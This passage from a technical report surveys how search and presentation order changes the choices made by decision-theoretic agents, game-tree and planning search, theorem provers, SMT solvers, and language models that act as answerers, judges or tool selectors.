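Extending the result to logical inductors runs into the second of Garrabrant's two obstacles. Suppose the agent is eligible for a bonus only if a fair coin lands heads. The bonus is 100 dollars times the probability a powerful predictor assigns to the agent having taken the 5 if the coin had landed tails. The agent sees the coin, but the predictor doesn't. The best policy is to take the 5 on tails and the 10 on heads, which brings 57.50 dollars on average. But once the agent sees tails, the 10 is worth more than the 5, so it takes the 10 on both heads and tails and gets only 10 dollars.

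UDT solves such problems by choosing a policy using the beliefs the agent had before it saw the coin. A logical inductor has no good earlier beliefs to use, since its initial beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a version of UDT would work if the inductor's beliefs met some extra consistency conditions, but they haven't proved it.

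## Order in tree search and in choice from a list

An agent that never reasons about itself can still choose differently when it searches in a different order, because it may stop before it has seen every option. Suppose someone selling a house will accept any offer above $15,000. One buyer would pay $16,000 and another $25,000. If the seller has to answer each buyer before the next one arrives, the seller sells to whoever comes first, so the order of the visits can cost the seller $9,000.

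The prices come from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon saw no evidence that people do the calculations that economists' models of choice require. He described a simpler procedure, satisficing, in which the agent examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. This can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 lines of play, but in two positions he tried, a player looking only for a clearly good move had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

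To predict what a satisficer will choose, we need to know its search order. In the house sale, the seller considers buyers in the order they arrive. A chess player who has several ways to force checkmate will usually play the first one they notice, and Simon pointed out that no theory predicts which one they will notice first.

The seller can reduce the effect of order by setting a better minimum price. Simon showed that the best minimum for today is the price the seller can expect by waiting. For example, suppose the seller has two days, must sell on the second, and each day is equally likely to bring an offer of $16,000 or $25,000. The second day's offer averages $20,500, so the seller should refuse $16,000 on the first day. With this minimum, if the two days bring one offer of each size, the house sells for $25,000 in either order. But to calculate the minimum, the seller needs to know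 how likely each future offer is. Simon thought people instead start with a high minimum and adjust it as offers come in.

### What a consistent chooser can do with a list

In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) show how much order can matter to agents that look at the whole list and satisfy a condition called partition independence. Under this condition, if a list is cut in two at any point, choosing from each part and then between the two winners, kept in their original order, gives the same result as choosing from the whole list at once.

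Many plausible rules fail this test. One is to go through the list until the options get worse and take the last one before the drop. Someone who follows this rule with bills worth 5, 3 and 10 dollars, in that order, takes the 5. If we cut the list after the 5, they take the 5 from the first part and the 10 from the second, and then choose the 10 over the 5.

A bias towards the current choice can also fail, because the result can depend on how the list is split. Suppose an agent gives up the bill it holds only for one worth at least 3 dollars more. If it sees bills worth 5, 7 and 9 dollars in that order, it keeps the 5 over the 7, then switches to the 9. If the list is split after the 5 and the agent chooses from the second part first, it keeps the 7 over the 9. It then compares the 5 with the 7 and keeps the 5.

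Rubinstein and Salant prove that an agent satisfies partition independence only if it ranks all the options, possibly with ties, and takes one of the highest-ranked. Order can only break ties, and within each group of tied options the agent always takes the first on the list or always takes the last. The proof starts by offering the agent two options in both orders. The agent takes either the same option both times, the first listed both times, or the last listed both times. Partition independence then implies that these choices fit a single ranking, and that the agent can't sometimes favour the first option and sometimes the last within the same group of ties.

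The condition makes choices consistent but not necessarily good, because options tied in the agent's ranking can have different payoffs. A satisficer meets the condition. It treats all satisfactory options as tied and takes the first, or takes the last option on the list if none is satisfactory. So the program that accepts the first bill worth at least 4 dollars meets the condition, although order can cost it 5 dollars.

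People often can't evaluate a whole list, and what they choose to look at depends on its order. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with room for one more article. The students had time to read three of seven candidates, which were numbered arbitrarily. Of the students, 79% would read paper 1 and only 14% would read paper 5. The most common selections were the first three papers (39%) and the first, middle and last (19%).

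An editor who perfectly judges the papers they read will therefore usually miss the best paper if it is number 5. Rubinstein and Salant suggest that adding two more papers to the end of the list could help paper 5 by putting it in the middle, though they didn't test a list of nine. Partition independence rules out this effect, because under it extra options never make an existing one more likely to win.

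### Move order in alpha-beta search

A program that plays chess or checkers has to consider the opponent's replies as well as its own moves. In minimax search, the standard method, the program assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Here is a small example with three moves and three possible replies to each, where the numbers are the program's final scores:

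| Program's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The program should play C, which guarantees at least 7. A plain minimax search scores all nine final positions to find this out. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer but skips positions that can't affect it. If it examines the moves in the order C, B, A, it works like this:

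1. It scores all three replies to C and finds that C is worth 7.
2. The first reply to B gives 4, so B is worth at most 4. The program drops B without looking at the other two replies.
3. The first reply to A gives 2, so the program drops A too.

This requires scoring five positions. In the order A, B, C, the program has to score all nine, because each move turns out better than the one before and it can't drop any of them early. It plays C in both cases. Order changes how much work a completed search takes, but not the value it computes.

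In larger trees, move order greatly changes how many positions a program has to score. Suppose there are b moves in every position and the program looks d moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. Plain minimax scores b^d final positions, and so does alpha-beta if it always tries the worst move first. According to *Alpha-beta pruning*, a guide for chess programmers, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that alpha-beta needs to score only 2b^(d/2) − 1 positions, for even d, if it always tries the best move first. With b = 10 and d = 4, that is 199 positions instead of 10,000. A typical chess position has about 35 moves, so the same depth takes 2,449 positions instead of about 1.5 million. With good move ordering, a program can search nearly twice as deep in the same time.

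### How a deadline or a tie changes the move

Suppose the program has time to score only five positions and plays the best move it has finished evaluating. If it searches in the order C, B, A, it completes the search and plays C. If it searches in the order A, B, C, it scores all three replies to A and two of the replies to B before time runs out. A is then the only move it has finished evaluating, so it plays A and can be held to 2 points instead of 7.

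If B's 4 were a 7, B and C would both be worth 7. Most programs replace their current choice only when they find something strictly better, so they would play B if they searched in the order A, B, C, and C if they searched in the order C, B, A. The difference is harmless if 7 is the true value of both moves, but scores in a real game are usually estimates, and two moves with the same estimate may not be equally good.

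Choosing at random among tied moves removes the bias towards whichever comes first, but it makes the program's play harder to reproduce and, in alpha-beta search, requires scoring more positions. After finding that C is worth 7, the program normally stops examining B as soon as one reply gives 7, which shows only that B is worth at most 7. If B's other two replies gave 1 and 3, B would be worth 1, and a coin toss between B and C could lose 6 points. To confirm the tie, the program has to score B's other replies, which raises the total from five positions to seven.

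Programs that must choose a move before a deadline usually use iterative deepening. They search one move ahead, then two, then three, until time runs out. They always have a move ready from the last completed search, and they can use each search to decide which moves to try first in the next. The alpha-beta program in *A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem* (Kishimoto and Müller, 2004), for example, starts with the best move from the previous search.

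Iterative deepening repeats work. With ten moves per position and perfect ordering, searches to depths 1, 2 and 3 examine 10, 19 and 109 positions, which adds 138 to the 199 examined at depth 4. The extra work is worthwhile if the shallow searches improve the ordering, since a badly ordered search to depth 4 could examine 10,000 positions. But a shallow search can prefer the wrong move, and move order still affects how deep the program gets before the deadline. Iterative deepening therefore limits the harm from bad ordering, but the program's choice can still depend on move order.

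### When a stored value depends on the route

In the cases so far, order has not changed the value of a completed search, but it can when the program reuses earlier results. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so game programs store the value of each position they have searched and look it up when they reach that position again. This typically makes a chess program at least twice as fast, according to *The Graph-History Interaction* (Campbell, 1985).

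The trouble is that the value of a position can depend on how the players got there. Many programs score a line of play as a draw as soon as a position repeats within it. Campbell gives a chess endgame in which this leads to a wrong stored value:

1. The program first tries moving White's king to b5. Black's king goes to e6 and White's to a6. Call the resulting position P.
2. From P, Black's king goes to d5, White's returns to b5 and Black's returns to e6. This repeats an earlier position, so the program scores the line as a draw. White has no better move after Black's king goes to d5, so the program stores "draw" for P.
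3. The program then tries starting with White's king to a5. Black's king goes to e6 and White's to a6, which gives P again.
4. The program looks up P, finds "draw" and searches no further. But on this route, the king moves in step 2 don't repeat anything, and White can continue with the king to c6 and win.

The program misses the win even though it searches deep enough to find it. If it had tried a5 first, it would have had no stored draw to reuse. This is the graph-history interaction problem. The opposite error occurs when a program stores a value on a route without a repetition and then uses it on a route that has one.

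This error arises because the program, as a shortcut, treats two different situations as identical. The search order determines which of them gets the wrong value. None of the three sources of order-dependence described at the start of the report explains the error, because the program finishes its search, no moves need to tie, and nothing in the position depends on what the program will choose. An evaluation method that is itself sensitive to order is therefore a fourth source.

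Campbell found that a program can avoid the stored-draw error by not saving values that depend on a repetition. The program loses little, because a repetition four moves long affects only four positions. He found no way for an ordinary depth-first program to detect the opposite error. He noted that iterative deepening avoids most cases in practice, though programs that search only selected moves remain at greater risk. Andrew Palay, who first described the problem, had found it in only 3 of 300 test positions and left it unfixed.

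Rare errors matter more when the aim is to prove who wins. Kishimoto and Müller ran a proof-searching program on 200 checkers positions, searching at most 10 million positions for each. The version that ignored the problem solved 144, but 18 of its proofs that the first player couldn't win were incorrect. With alpha-beta search, 8 of 111 solutions were incorrect. On 140 Go positions, the programs that ignored the problem gave the right answers, but a few of their proofs were invalid.

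Their remedy stores the route along with each proved result. When the program reaches the same position by another route, it replays the stored proof to check that it still works, which is much faster than searching again. The corrected checkers program solved 143 positions without errors. On the 138 problems that every version solved, it searched slightly fewer positions than the faulty version. The largest overhead Kishimoto and Müller reported was in Go, where the corrected alpha-beta program searched about 2.5% more. An earlier solution for Go, which treated every route to a position as a separate case, had made searches more than 1,000 times larger.

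The guarantee covers only proved wins and losses, so the estimates for unsettled positions can still be wrong. It also requires the program to keep every proved result in memory, and Kishimoto and Müller left open which results a program could safely discard.

### Early samples in Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta search works poorly in games like Go, which have many moves and few reliable ways to score an unfinished game. Monte Carlo tree search instead estimates the value of a move by sampling continuations and averaging the results. It became famous through the Go program AlphaGo, and some planners use it to search over steps that a language model writes.

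*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes UCT, the most common version of Monte Carlo tree search, as a repeated loop. The program starts from the current position and selects moves until it reaches a position it hasn't visited. It estimates the value of that position, for example by playing random moves to the end of the game, and includes the result in the average for every position on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move with the highest average.

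To decide which move to sample next, the program gives each one a score:

average result + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of samples from the current position, n is the number that went through this move, and c controls exploration. The second term is large for moves with few samples, so the program eventually returns to a move that did badly at first. With enough samples, UCT finds the best move whatever the early results were.

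With few samples, the early results can decide which move the program plays. Suppose move X always returns 0.5, while move Y returns 0 once and 1 all the other times, so Y is better. Let c be 0.4, and let the program try each move once before it uses the formula. If Y's 0 comes first, the program samples X another 15 times before it samples Y again, so it would play X after ten samples in total. If Y's 0 comes second instead, the program returns to Y sooner and would play Y after ten samples.

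Because of this feedback, early samples matter more than they would in a simple average. An unlucky result lowers Y's estimate, and the low estimate prevents the program from collecting the results that would correct it. The two-bill agent has a similar problem, since it never takes the 10-dollar bill and so never learns what it is worth, but in UCT nothing makes the low estimate true.

Averaging also hides dangers that depend on a single reply. If 29 of the opponent's 30 replies give the program 0.1 and the other gives −1, the move is worth −1 against best play, but the plain average is about 0.06. UCT gradually concentrates on the opponent's strongest replies, but it has to find them first.

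Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied such traps in chess in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. In their terms, a move leads to a level-k trap if the opponent can then force a win in k of their own moves. They looked for shallow traps at several stages of 200 grandmaster games and found them in roughly 12% of positions after 47 moves, counting each side's moves separately. Shallow traps seem to be rare in Go, which may help explain why UCT did so much better there than in chess.

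They then gave UCT as many positions to search as minimax needs to find each trap, with c set to 0.4, the value that had worked best. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, its estimates for four boards were:

| Level of the trap | UCT's best move | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

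The correct value for every move in the last column is −1. UCT still ranked the traps below its best move, but at levels 5 and 7 the gap was 0.01 or less. In another test, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap and let UCT search up to ten times as many positions as minimax. UCT soon identified the level-3 trap as lost. For the deeper traps its estimate generally stayed above −0.15, although a few runs found the level-7 trap. UCT spent most of its time searching lines that seemed promising, far beyond the depth of the forced win.

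These experiments didn't vary the order of the samples, so they don't measure how often a different order would change the move. They do show that a good move and a losing one can differ by only 0.01, which a few samples can easily reverse. Better scoring doesn't fully solve the problem. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) found that UCT played chess worse than a shallow minimax search even with a high-quality evaluation of positions.

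An obvious remedy is to explore more widely. In the example with X and Y, raising c from 0.4 to 1.4 makes the program return to Y on its fifth sample instead of its eighteenth. But a program that explores more widely also uses more of its samples on bad moves and searches good ones less deeply.

Very wide exploration can even make additional search harmful. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied artificial games in which, whenever a player is winning, exactly one move keeps the win. They proved that with a budget of N positions, UCT can choose worse as it searches more if c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), even when it can evaluate every position perfectly. At such values, the program samples moves nearly evenly, and their averages become hard to tell apart because deep in the tree the good and bad moves lead to almost the same share of winning positions. For a budget of 1,000, the threshold is about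 8,500, far above any sensible setting. The theorem therefore applies only to extreme values of c, but their experiments suggest that UCT can also get worse with more search in a range of other artificial games.

No single value of c is safe for every problem, because narrow exploration also has a worst case. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) describes a tree designed by Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos in which the wrong action gives higher rewards near the start, but the best outcome lies at the end of the other path. The time UCT needs to find that outcome can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

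### Ties in planners

In planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as delivering a set of packages. The standard method for finding the lowest-cost plan is A*. For each partial plan, it adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, and always extends the plan with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete plan that A* selects has the lowest possible cost.

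The way A* breaks ties can't make that plan more expensive, but there may be millions of tied plans, and textbooks long advised programmers to choose among them arbitrarily. Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search*, tested how much the choice matters on 1,104 problems from planning competitions, with five minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. With the same estimate of remaining cost, A* solved 443 problems when it extended the oldest tied plan first and 558 when it extended the newest first. As in the small game tree, the order changes only how much work the search takes, but under a deadline the extra work can keep the search from finishing.

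Most planners first break ties in favour of the plan with the lowest estimated remaining cost. This rule narrowed the gap to 558 problems solved with the oldest first and 565 with the newest first. It helps much less when many actions are free, for example when a delivery company counts only fuel, so loading a truck costs nothing. Many partial plans then have the same cost so far and the same estimate. On 620 problems of this kind, A* solved 256 with the oldest first and 279 with the newest first.

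Random tie-breaking solved only about 262 problems. Asai and Fukunaga explain that it behaves much like taking the oldest plan first. If 100 tied plans are one step into the region of ties and one is two steps in, a random draw picks the deeper plan only 1 time in 101. They therefore had A* alternate between depths and choose at random only within each depth, which raised the number solved to about 288.

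The extra bookkeeping takes time. With a different estimate that is much faster to compute, taking turns between depths slightly reduced the number of competition problems solved, from 491 to 487 when the oldest plan came first within each depth. *Analyzing Tie-Breaking Strategies for the A∗ Algorithm* proves that the common rules don't always keep the search as small as possible. It proposes a rule based on adjusted action costs that does.

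Asai and Fukunaga cite a 2015 study by Mauro Vallati and colleagues, who found that the order in which an input file lists the available actions can significantly affect satisficing planners, which accept any workable plan. In their own earlier tests of optimising planners, which look for an optimal plan, Asai and Fukunaga found no statistically significant effect from randomly renaming the actions. This fits the difference between the two kinds of planner, since a satisficing planner can stop at the first plan it finds, whereas an optimising planner must first rule out any better one.

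## Order in working theorem provers

Like a satisficing planner, a theorem prover can stop at the first solution it finds. Any valid proof will usually do, so it hardly matters which one the prover finds first. But provers normally run under a time limit, and a bad search order can make them run out of time before they find any proof.

### How a small change spreads

Vampire, a leading prover for first-order logic, adds the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. It keeps a waiting list of statements it has derived but not yet used. At each step it takes one from the list, combines it with the statements it has already used, and puts the results on the list.

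Vampire can favour short statements, which tend to lead to a contradiction sooner, but it also picks the oldest statement now and then so that every statement is eventually used. At a setting of 1:10, it picks one statement by age for every ten it picks by length.

Suppose a prover processes the shortest statement first and breaks ties by input order. If two statements are equally short and the first produces 50 even shorter ones, the prover processes all 50 before the second, which may be the one the proof needs. Swapping the two in the input would make the prover use the needed statement first, and it might finish before producing any of the 50. Each choice changes the list that the prover chooses from next, so two runs that differ in a single tie can soon have little in common.

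The theorem prover Vampire normally breaks ties the same way every time, which hides how much its success depends on luck. A modified version shuffles the input and makes many of the prover's arbitrary choices at random. It attempted each first-order problem in TPTP, a standard library of test problems, at least ten times, with about 15 seconds per attempt. It solved 8,720 problems every time and another 965, about a tenth of all the problems it solved, only some of the time.

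The runs solved 9,319 problems on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. A developer whose new technique solves 12 more problems than the old version may just have been lucky.

Some useful techniques make the outcome of a search less predictable. AVATAR, a method for splitting complicated statements into simpler cases, turned 661 problems from certain failures into certain successes and only 135 from certain successes into certain failures. But it also raised the number of problems with an uncertain outcome from 448 to 965.

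### Shuffled program-verification queries

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers determine whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. Program verifiers use them to check whether a program could ever violate its specification. The program passes if the solver proves that it couldn't. Developers have long complained that renaming a variable or moving a function could make a proof fail.

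In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They collected 17,043 queries from six verification projects and tested each one by separately shuffling its statements, renaming its symbols, and changing the solver's random seed, none of which affects the query's meaning. They tried 60 variants of each kind, with a one-minute limit per variant. Roughly, they called a query unstable if the solver succeeded on between 5% and 95% of the variants of one kind, or if the three kinds gave conflicting results.

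With the newest version of the solver Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The worst project, a version of the security program Komodo, had 5.0%, which means that about 100 of its 2,054 proofs might fail after an irrelevant edit. The rate is probably higher during development, because these were finished projects whose developers would already have fixed the most troublesome proofs.

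Shuffling was the most revealing test. In Komodo, shuffling alone exposed 36.9% of the unstable queries, renaming alone exposed 6.8%, and new seeds alone exposed 3.9%. When Zhou and colleagues raised the time limit to 150 seconds, the solver failed completely on fewer queries, but the unstable share stayed about the same.

They also traced some of the instability to specific changes in Z3's code. Between two versions released less than a year apart, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Two small changes, out of 1,453, caused 192 of these. Both affected the order in which Z3 arranges the parts of an "or" statement. Z3's developers had independently found the same two changes and have since fixed the problem.

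This fits the view in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, by Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, that much of the instability comes from fixable engineering problems. Two other papers also support that view. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, by Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, attributes 78% of the instability in existing query sets to irrelevant statements, which a tool can try to filter out beforehand. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification*, a 2025 paper on the verification tool Verus, reports that tests with Mariposa found no unstable queries among the 363 in one project and only 5 among the 1,472 in another. Still, some sensitivity is probably unavoidable, since a prover has to try some steps before others without a sure way to determine which ones the proof will need.

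*Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) proposes another remedy, which is to rewrite each query in a standard form before solving it. If every shuffled version of a query ended up in the same form, the solver would treat them all alike. But the standard order could be a slow one, and then the solver would be slow on every version.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, suggest choosing the order of statements for speed. They ran the solvers Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 query variants that differed only in that order. Among randomly chosen queries, at most 9% of any group was unstable. Among queries that had timed out on at least one of the solvers, the share reached 29% in one group. Slower queries also varied more in running time, relative to their average. In some cases the original order took nearly sixteen minutes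 and the best order took almost no time.

Evans and colleagues estimate that better ordering could cut Z3's time on one group of hard queries by as much as 38%. This matches the low end of their estimate for the standard deviation as a share of the average time, so it describes an order about one standard deviation faster than average. Nobody has shown how to find such an order in advance, but Evans and colleagues conjecture that machine learning could do it.

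### Random restarts and parallel searches

Trying several search orders can save a prover time even when there is no way to predict which orders are good. Suppose half of all orders find a proof in 1 minute and the other half take 100 minutes. A single run with a random order takes 50.5 minutes on average. If the prover stops after 1 minute and restarts with a new random order, it needs two attempts on average, so it finishes in about 2 minutes.

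Running ten orders at once is even faster. The chance that all ten are slow is 1 in 1,024, so the prover almost always finishes in 1 minute. This uses 10 minutes of processor time, which is more than restarting uses but much less than the average single run.

Restarting and running in parallel both work because proof times vary widely between orders. If every order took 50 minutes, restarting after 1 minute would never produce a proof, and ten parallel runs would do ten times the work without finding one sooner. Proof times in real provers do sometimes vary widely. On one TPTP problem, under some settings, the randomised Vampire either found a proof quickly or needed far longer, with almost nothing in between.

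Across the library, a second random run solved about 137 more problems on average. A single run twice as long would also have solved some of these, so the new order doesn't account for the whole gain. randoCoP, a randomised version of the prover leanCoP, also solved more problems than the original when restarted several times with different seeds.

According to *The Vampire Diary* (2025), running Vampire with a single strategy is usually undesirable. For everyday use, its developers recommend giving it a schedule of different strategies and letting it use all the computer's processor cores.

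### Search order in AI provers

Many AI provers write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose kernel, a small trusted program, checks every proof. In a step-by-step prover, a language model is given what remains to be proved and generates commands called tactics. Each tactic that Lean accepts produces a new partial proof, and the search algorithm selects which partial proof to extend next.

Best-first search extends the one with the highest score. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, use this score for a partial proof with L steps:

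score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first tactic, and so on. α controls how strongly the search favours short proofs. For example, one partial proof might have two steps, each with probability 0.5, and another might have four steps, each with probability 0.6. With α = 0, their scores are −1.39 and −2.04, so the prover extends the shorter one. With α = 1, they are −0.69 and −0.51, so it extends the longer one. *LeanProgress* (2025) corrects for length differently, by including a prediction of how many steps remain.

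With α = 0.5, BFS-Prover solved 70.83% of miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems. Combining the proofs from runs with α at 0, 0.5 and 1 raised this to 72.95%, or about five more problems. An older prover that used Monte Carlo tree search solved 63.5%, which is weak evidence about search order because the two provers used different models and BFS-Prover's search budget was twelve times as large.

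Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, provide a much cleaner comparison. They gave the same language model 256 attempts at a tactic for each of 458 theorems and varied how the search used them. They then repeated the test after training the model to expect several tries at each step. The percentages of theorems proved were:

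| Search method | Standard training | Training for several tries |
|---|---|---|
| Best-first | 23.8 | 26.9 |
| Separate attempts from the start | 21.2 | 25.1 |
| Depth-first, usually returning to promising states | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Depth-first, returning to random states | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 20.3 | 25.1 |
| Plain depth-first | 19.2 | 23.6 |

With standard training, best-first search proved 109 theorems and plain depth-first search proved 88, so depth-first order lost up to 21 theorems. The better training helped about as much, since plain depth-first search with the better-trained model nearly matched best-first search with the standard model. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested whether the training made a significant difference, but not whether the search methods did. The theorems had known proofs of two to five steps, and the ranking of the search methods could change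 for theorems with longer proofs.

*Reap* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a prover that uses Monte Carlo tree search. The prover normally guides its search by predicting how much work each partial proof still needs. With these predictions, it solved 195 of the miniF2F problems. Without them, the model's tactic probabilities still guided the search, and the prover solved 193, though its proofs were about one step longer on average. Raising the search budget sixteenfold increased the number solved from 188 to 195, whereas reinforcement learning raised the share of solved problems from 62.3% to 79.9%.

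Reap also orders subgoals when a tactic leaves several that all need proofs. It prioritizes the hardest because, if that one can't be proved, time spent on the others is wasted.

Order can also determine which proof a prover finds. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that works on the partial proof with the lowest estimated cost to finish. With a budget of $3 per problem, it solved 96.3% of 80 university-level competition problems, while an agent that worked in one long conversation solved 80.0%. Much of the gain came from splitting the work into shorter conversations, so it isn't clear how much the order contributed.

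On 20 problems, Jain and colleagues changed the score to favour short proofs, and the resulting proofs were on average 21% shorter than the other agent's. When they changed it to favour proofs that stay within the theorem's own subject, references to results from outside the subject fell by 42%. The Lean kernel checked every proof, so changing the score didn't relax the standard of correctness.

### Why a proof checker doesn't protect the agent

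A bad search order can slow a theorem prover or make it miss a proof it would otherwise have found, but it can't make a false statement true. Reap's search can mark a theorem as solved when a tactic has only postponed part of the work, so the program replays the finished proof from the beginning and has Lean check it. That check doesn't depend on how the search found the proof. Running out of time doesn't change whether a statement is true either, and another order may still lead to a proof.

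Checking proofs isn't enough to keep a proof-based agent from choosing badly. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the $5 bill because it finds a valid proof that taking the $10 bill yields 0, and a proof checker would accept that proof. If we reverse the order in which the agent tests outcomes for the $10 bill, so that it starts with 10, it takes the $10 bill. "A()=10 implies U()=0" is then false, so a sound system can't prove it.

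The search order is part of A's code, so strictly speaking, the sentence now describes a different program. The old proof remains valid for the old program. Reordering a mathematical prover's search also produces a different program, but the theorem about prime numbers stays the same because it doesn't mention the prover. An ordinary prover would be more like the agent if it had to prove that its own search will succeed within 15 seconds, since shuffling its input could change whether that is true.

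This also limits how much restarts and parallel searches can help an agent. A prover can accept the first proof it finds, because any valid proof establishes the theorem. But an agent that ran ten searches at once and acted on the first proof that some action was best could still be acting on a spurious proof.

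## The order in which options are shown to a language model

Shuffling the options in a language model's prompt can change its answer, whereas a theorem prover given shuffled input may fail to find a proof in time. The language model computes its answer from the whole prompt as one sequence of text, so the same five tools in a different order are a different input, and nothing in the usual design guarantees that the model will make the same choice. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list, and a model can have it without reasoning about its choice.

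### Counting changed choices

To test for position bias, researchers show a model the same options in several orders, keep the rest of the prompt fixed, and count how often the choice changes. Four options have 24 possible orders, so many studies use only the four rotations, in which each option appears once in each position: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. A model that always picks the first option will choose a different one in each rotation.

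Some changes in a model's pick are due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) measured this by repeating 493 comparisons exactly, and the model changed its pick in 1.4% of them. When the two options were swapped, it changed its pick in nearly 9% of comparisons, so chance explains only a small part of those changes.

A count of changes doesn't show which places a model favours. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, therefore use two numbers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes across the rotations. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters A to D. They prove that the two multiply to give the unevenness of all the model's answers:

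overall unevenness = flip rate × positional skew

The overall unevenness in how often a model picks each letter is the share of questions on which its answer changes, multiplied by the skew on those questions. If the model chooses the same option in all four rotations, that question adds one answer to each letter, so only the other questions can make the totals uneven. Suppose one model changes its answer on 80% of questions with a skew of 0.05, and another does so on 10% with a skew of 0.40. Both have an overall unevenness of 0.04, although the first is unreliable on eight times as many questions.

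Across 41 models and 12 tests, Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models change their answers less often when the options are reordered. Changes are most common on questions where the model gives its top two options similar probabilities, so order seems to act partly as a tie-breaker.

### From early tests to current models

Two groups reported in 2023 that the order of options affects how language models answer multiple-choice questions. Chujie Zheng and colleagues found that models favour certain answer letters whatever the letters stand for. Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka suggested that order matters when a model is unsure between its leading options.

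*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) showed a related effect in reasoning problems. The premises "if it rains, the match is off", "if the match is off, the pub is full" and "it is raining" imply the same things in any order. But the models did best when premises came in the order a solution uses them, and their performance fell by more than 30% when they had to jump back and forth between premises. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence of how much premise order matters today.

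For multiple-choice questions there are recent measurements. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, took about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. They put every correct answer at A, then every correct answer at B, and so on. The gaps in accuracy between the best and worst letter, in percentage points, were:

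| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The table only loosely supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are less biased. When answering directly, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a wider gap than the 8-billion-parameter version. Language also matters, as GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points on Chinese questions, even with step-by-step reasoning. Thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, showed the clearest improvement, and Li and colleagues describe them as nearly immune.

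Exam questions are a favourable case, however, because a capable model often knows the one right answer, whereas it is less clear which of two texts is better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared pairs of summaries in both orders and had to name a winner each time. Swapping the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, and the other two models fell in between.

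A model can favour the second option instead of the first. According to *BayesJudge* (2026), when Claude Haiku 4.5 saw pairs of texts in both orders, it picked whichever text came second both times in 794 cases and whichever came first both times in only one. In other tests the bias is slight. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) shuffled five possible responses to each military crisis, and Claude chose whichever came first 22.1% of the time, compared with 20% for an unbiased model.

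A model can show position bias even when it can tell the options apart. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a sound research design and a version with a flaw, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes chose the sound design in one order and the flawed one in the other. In 92% of those cases, its explanation for the correct choice identified the real flaw.

### Choosing among tools and products

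Many agents built on language models pick from a list of tools that do the same job, such as several weather services. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools. They wrote 100 requests for each group and ran every request with all five rotations of the list. They measured positional bias as the share of choices that would have to change position for all five positions to be chosen equally often. This is 0 for an unbiased model and 0.8 for one that always picks the same position.

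The scores ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Position mattered most in groups of tools where the model had no strong favourite, which again suggests that it used position to break ties.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The tests ran in August and September 2026, with thinking switched off or set to a minimum. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, every model picked the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials.

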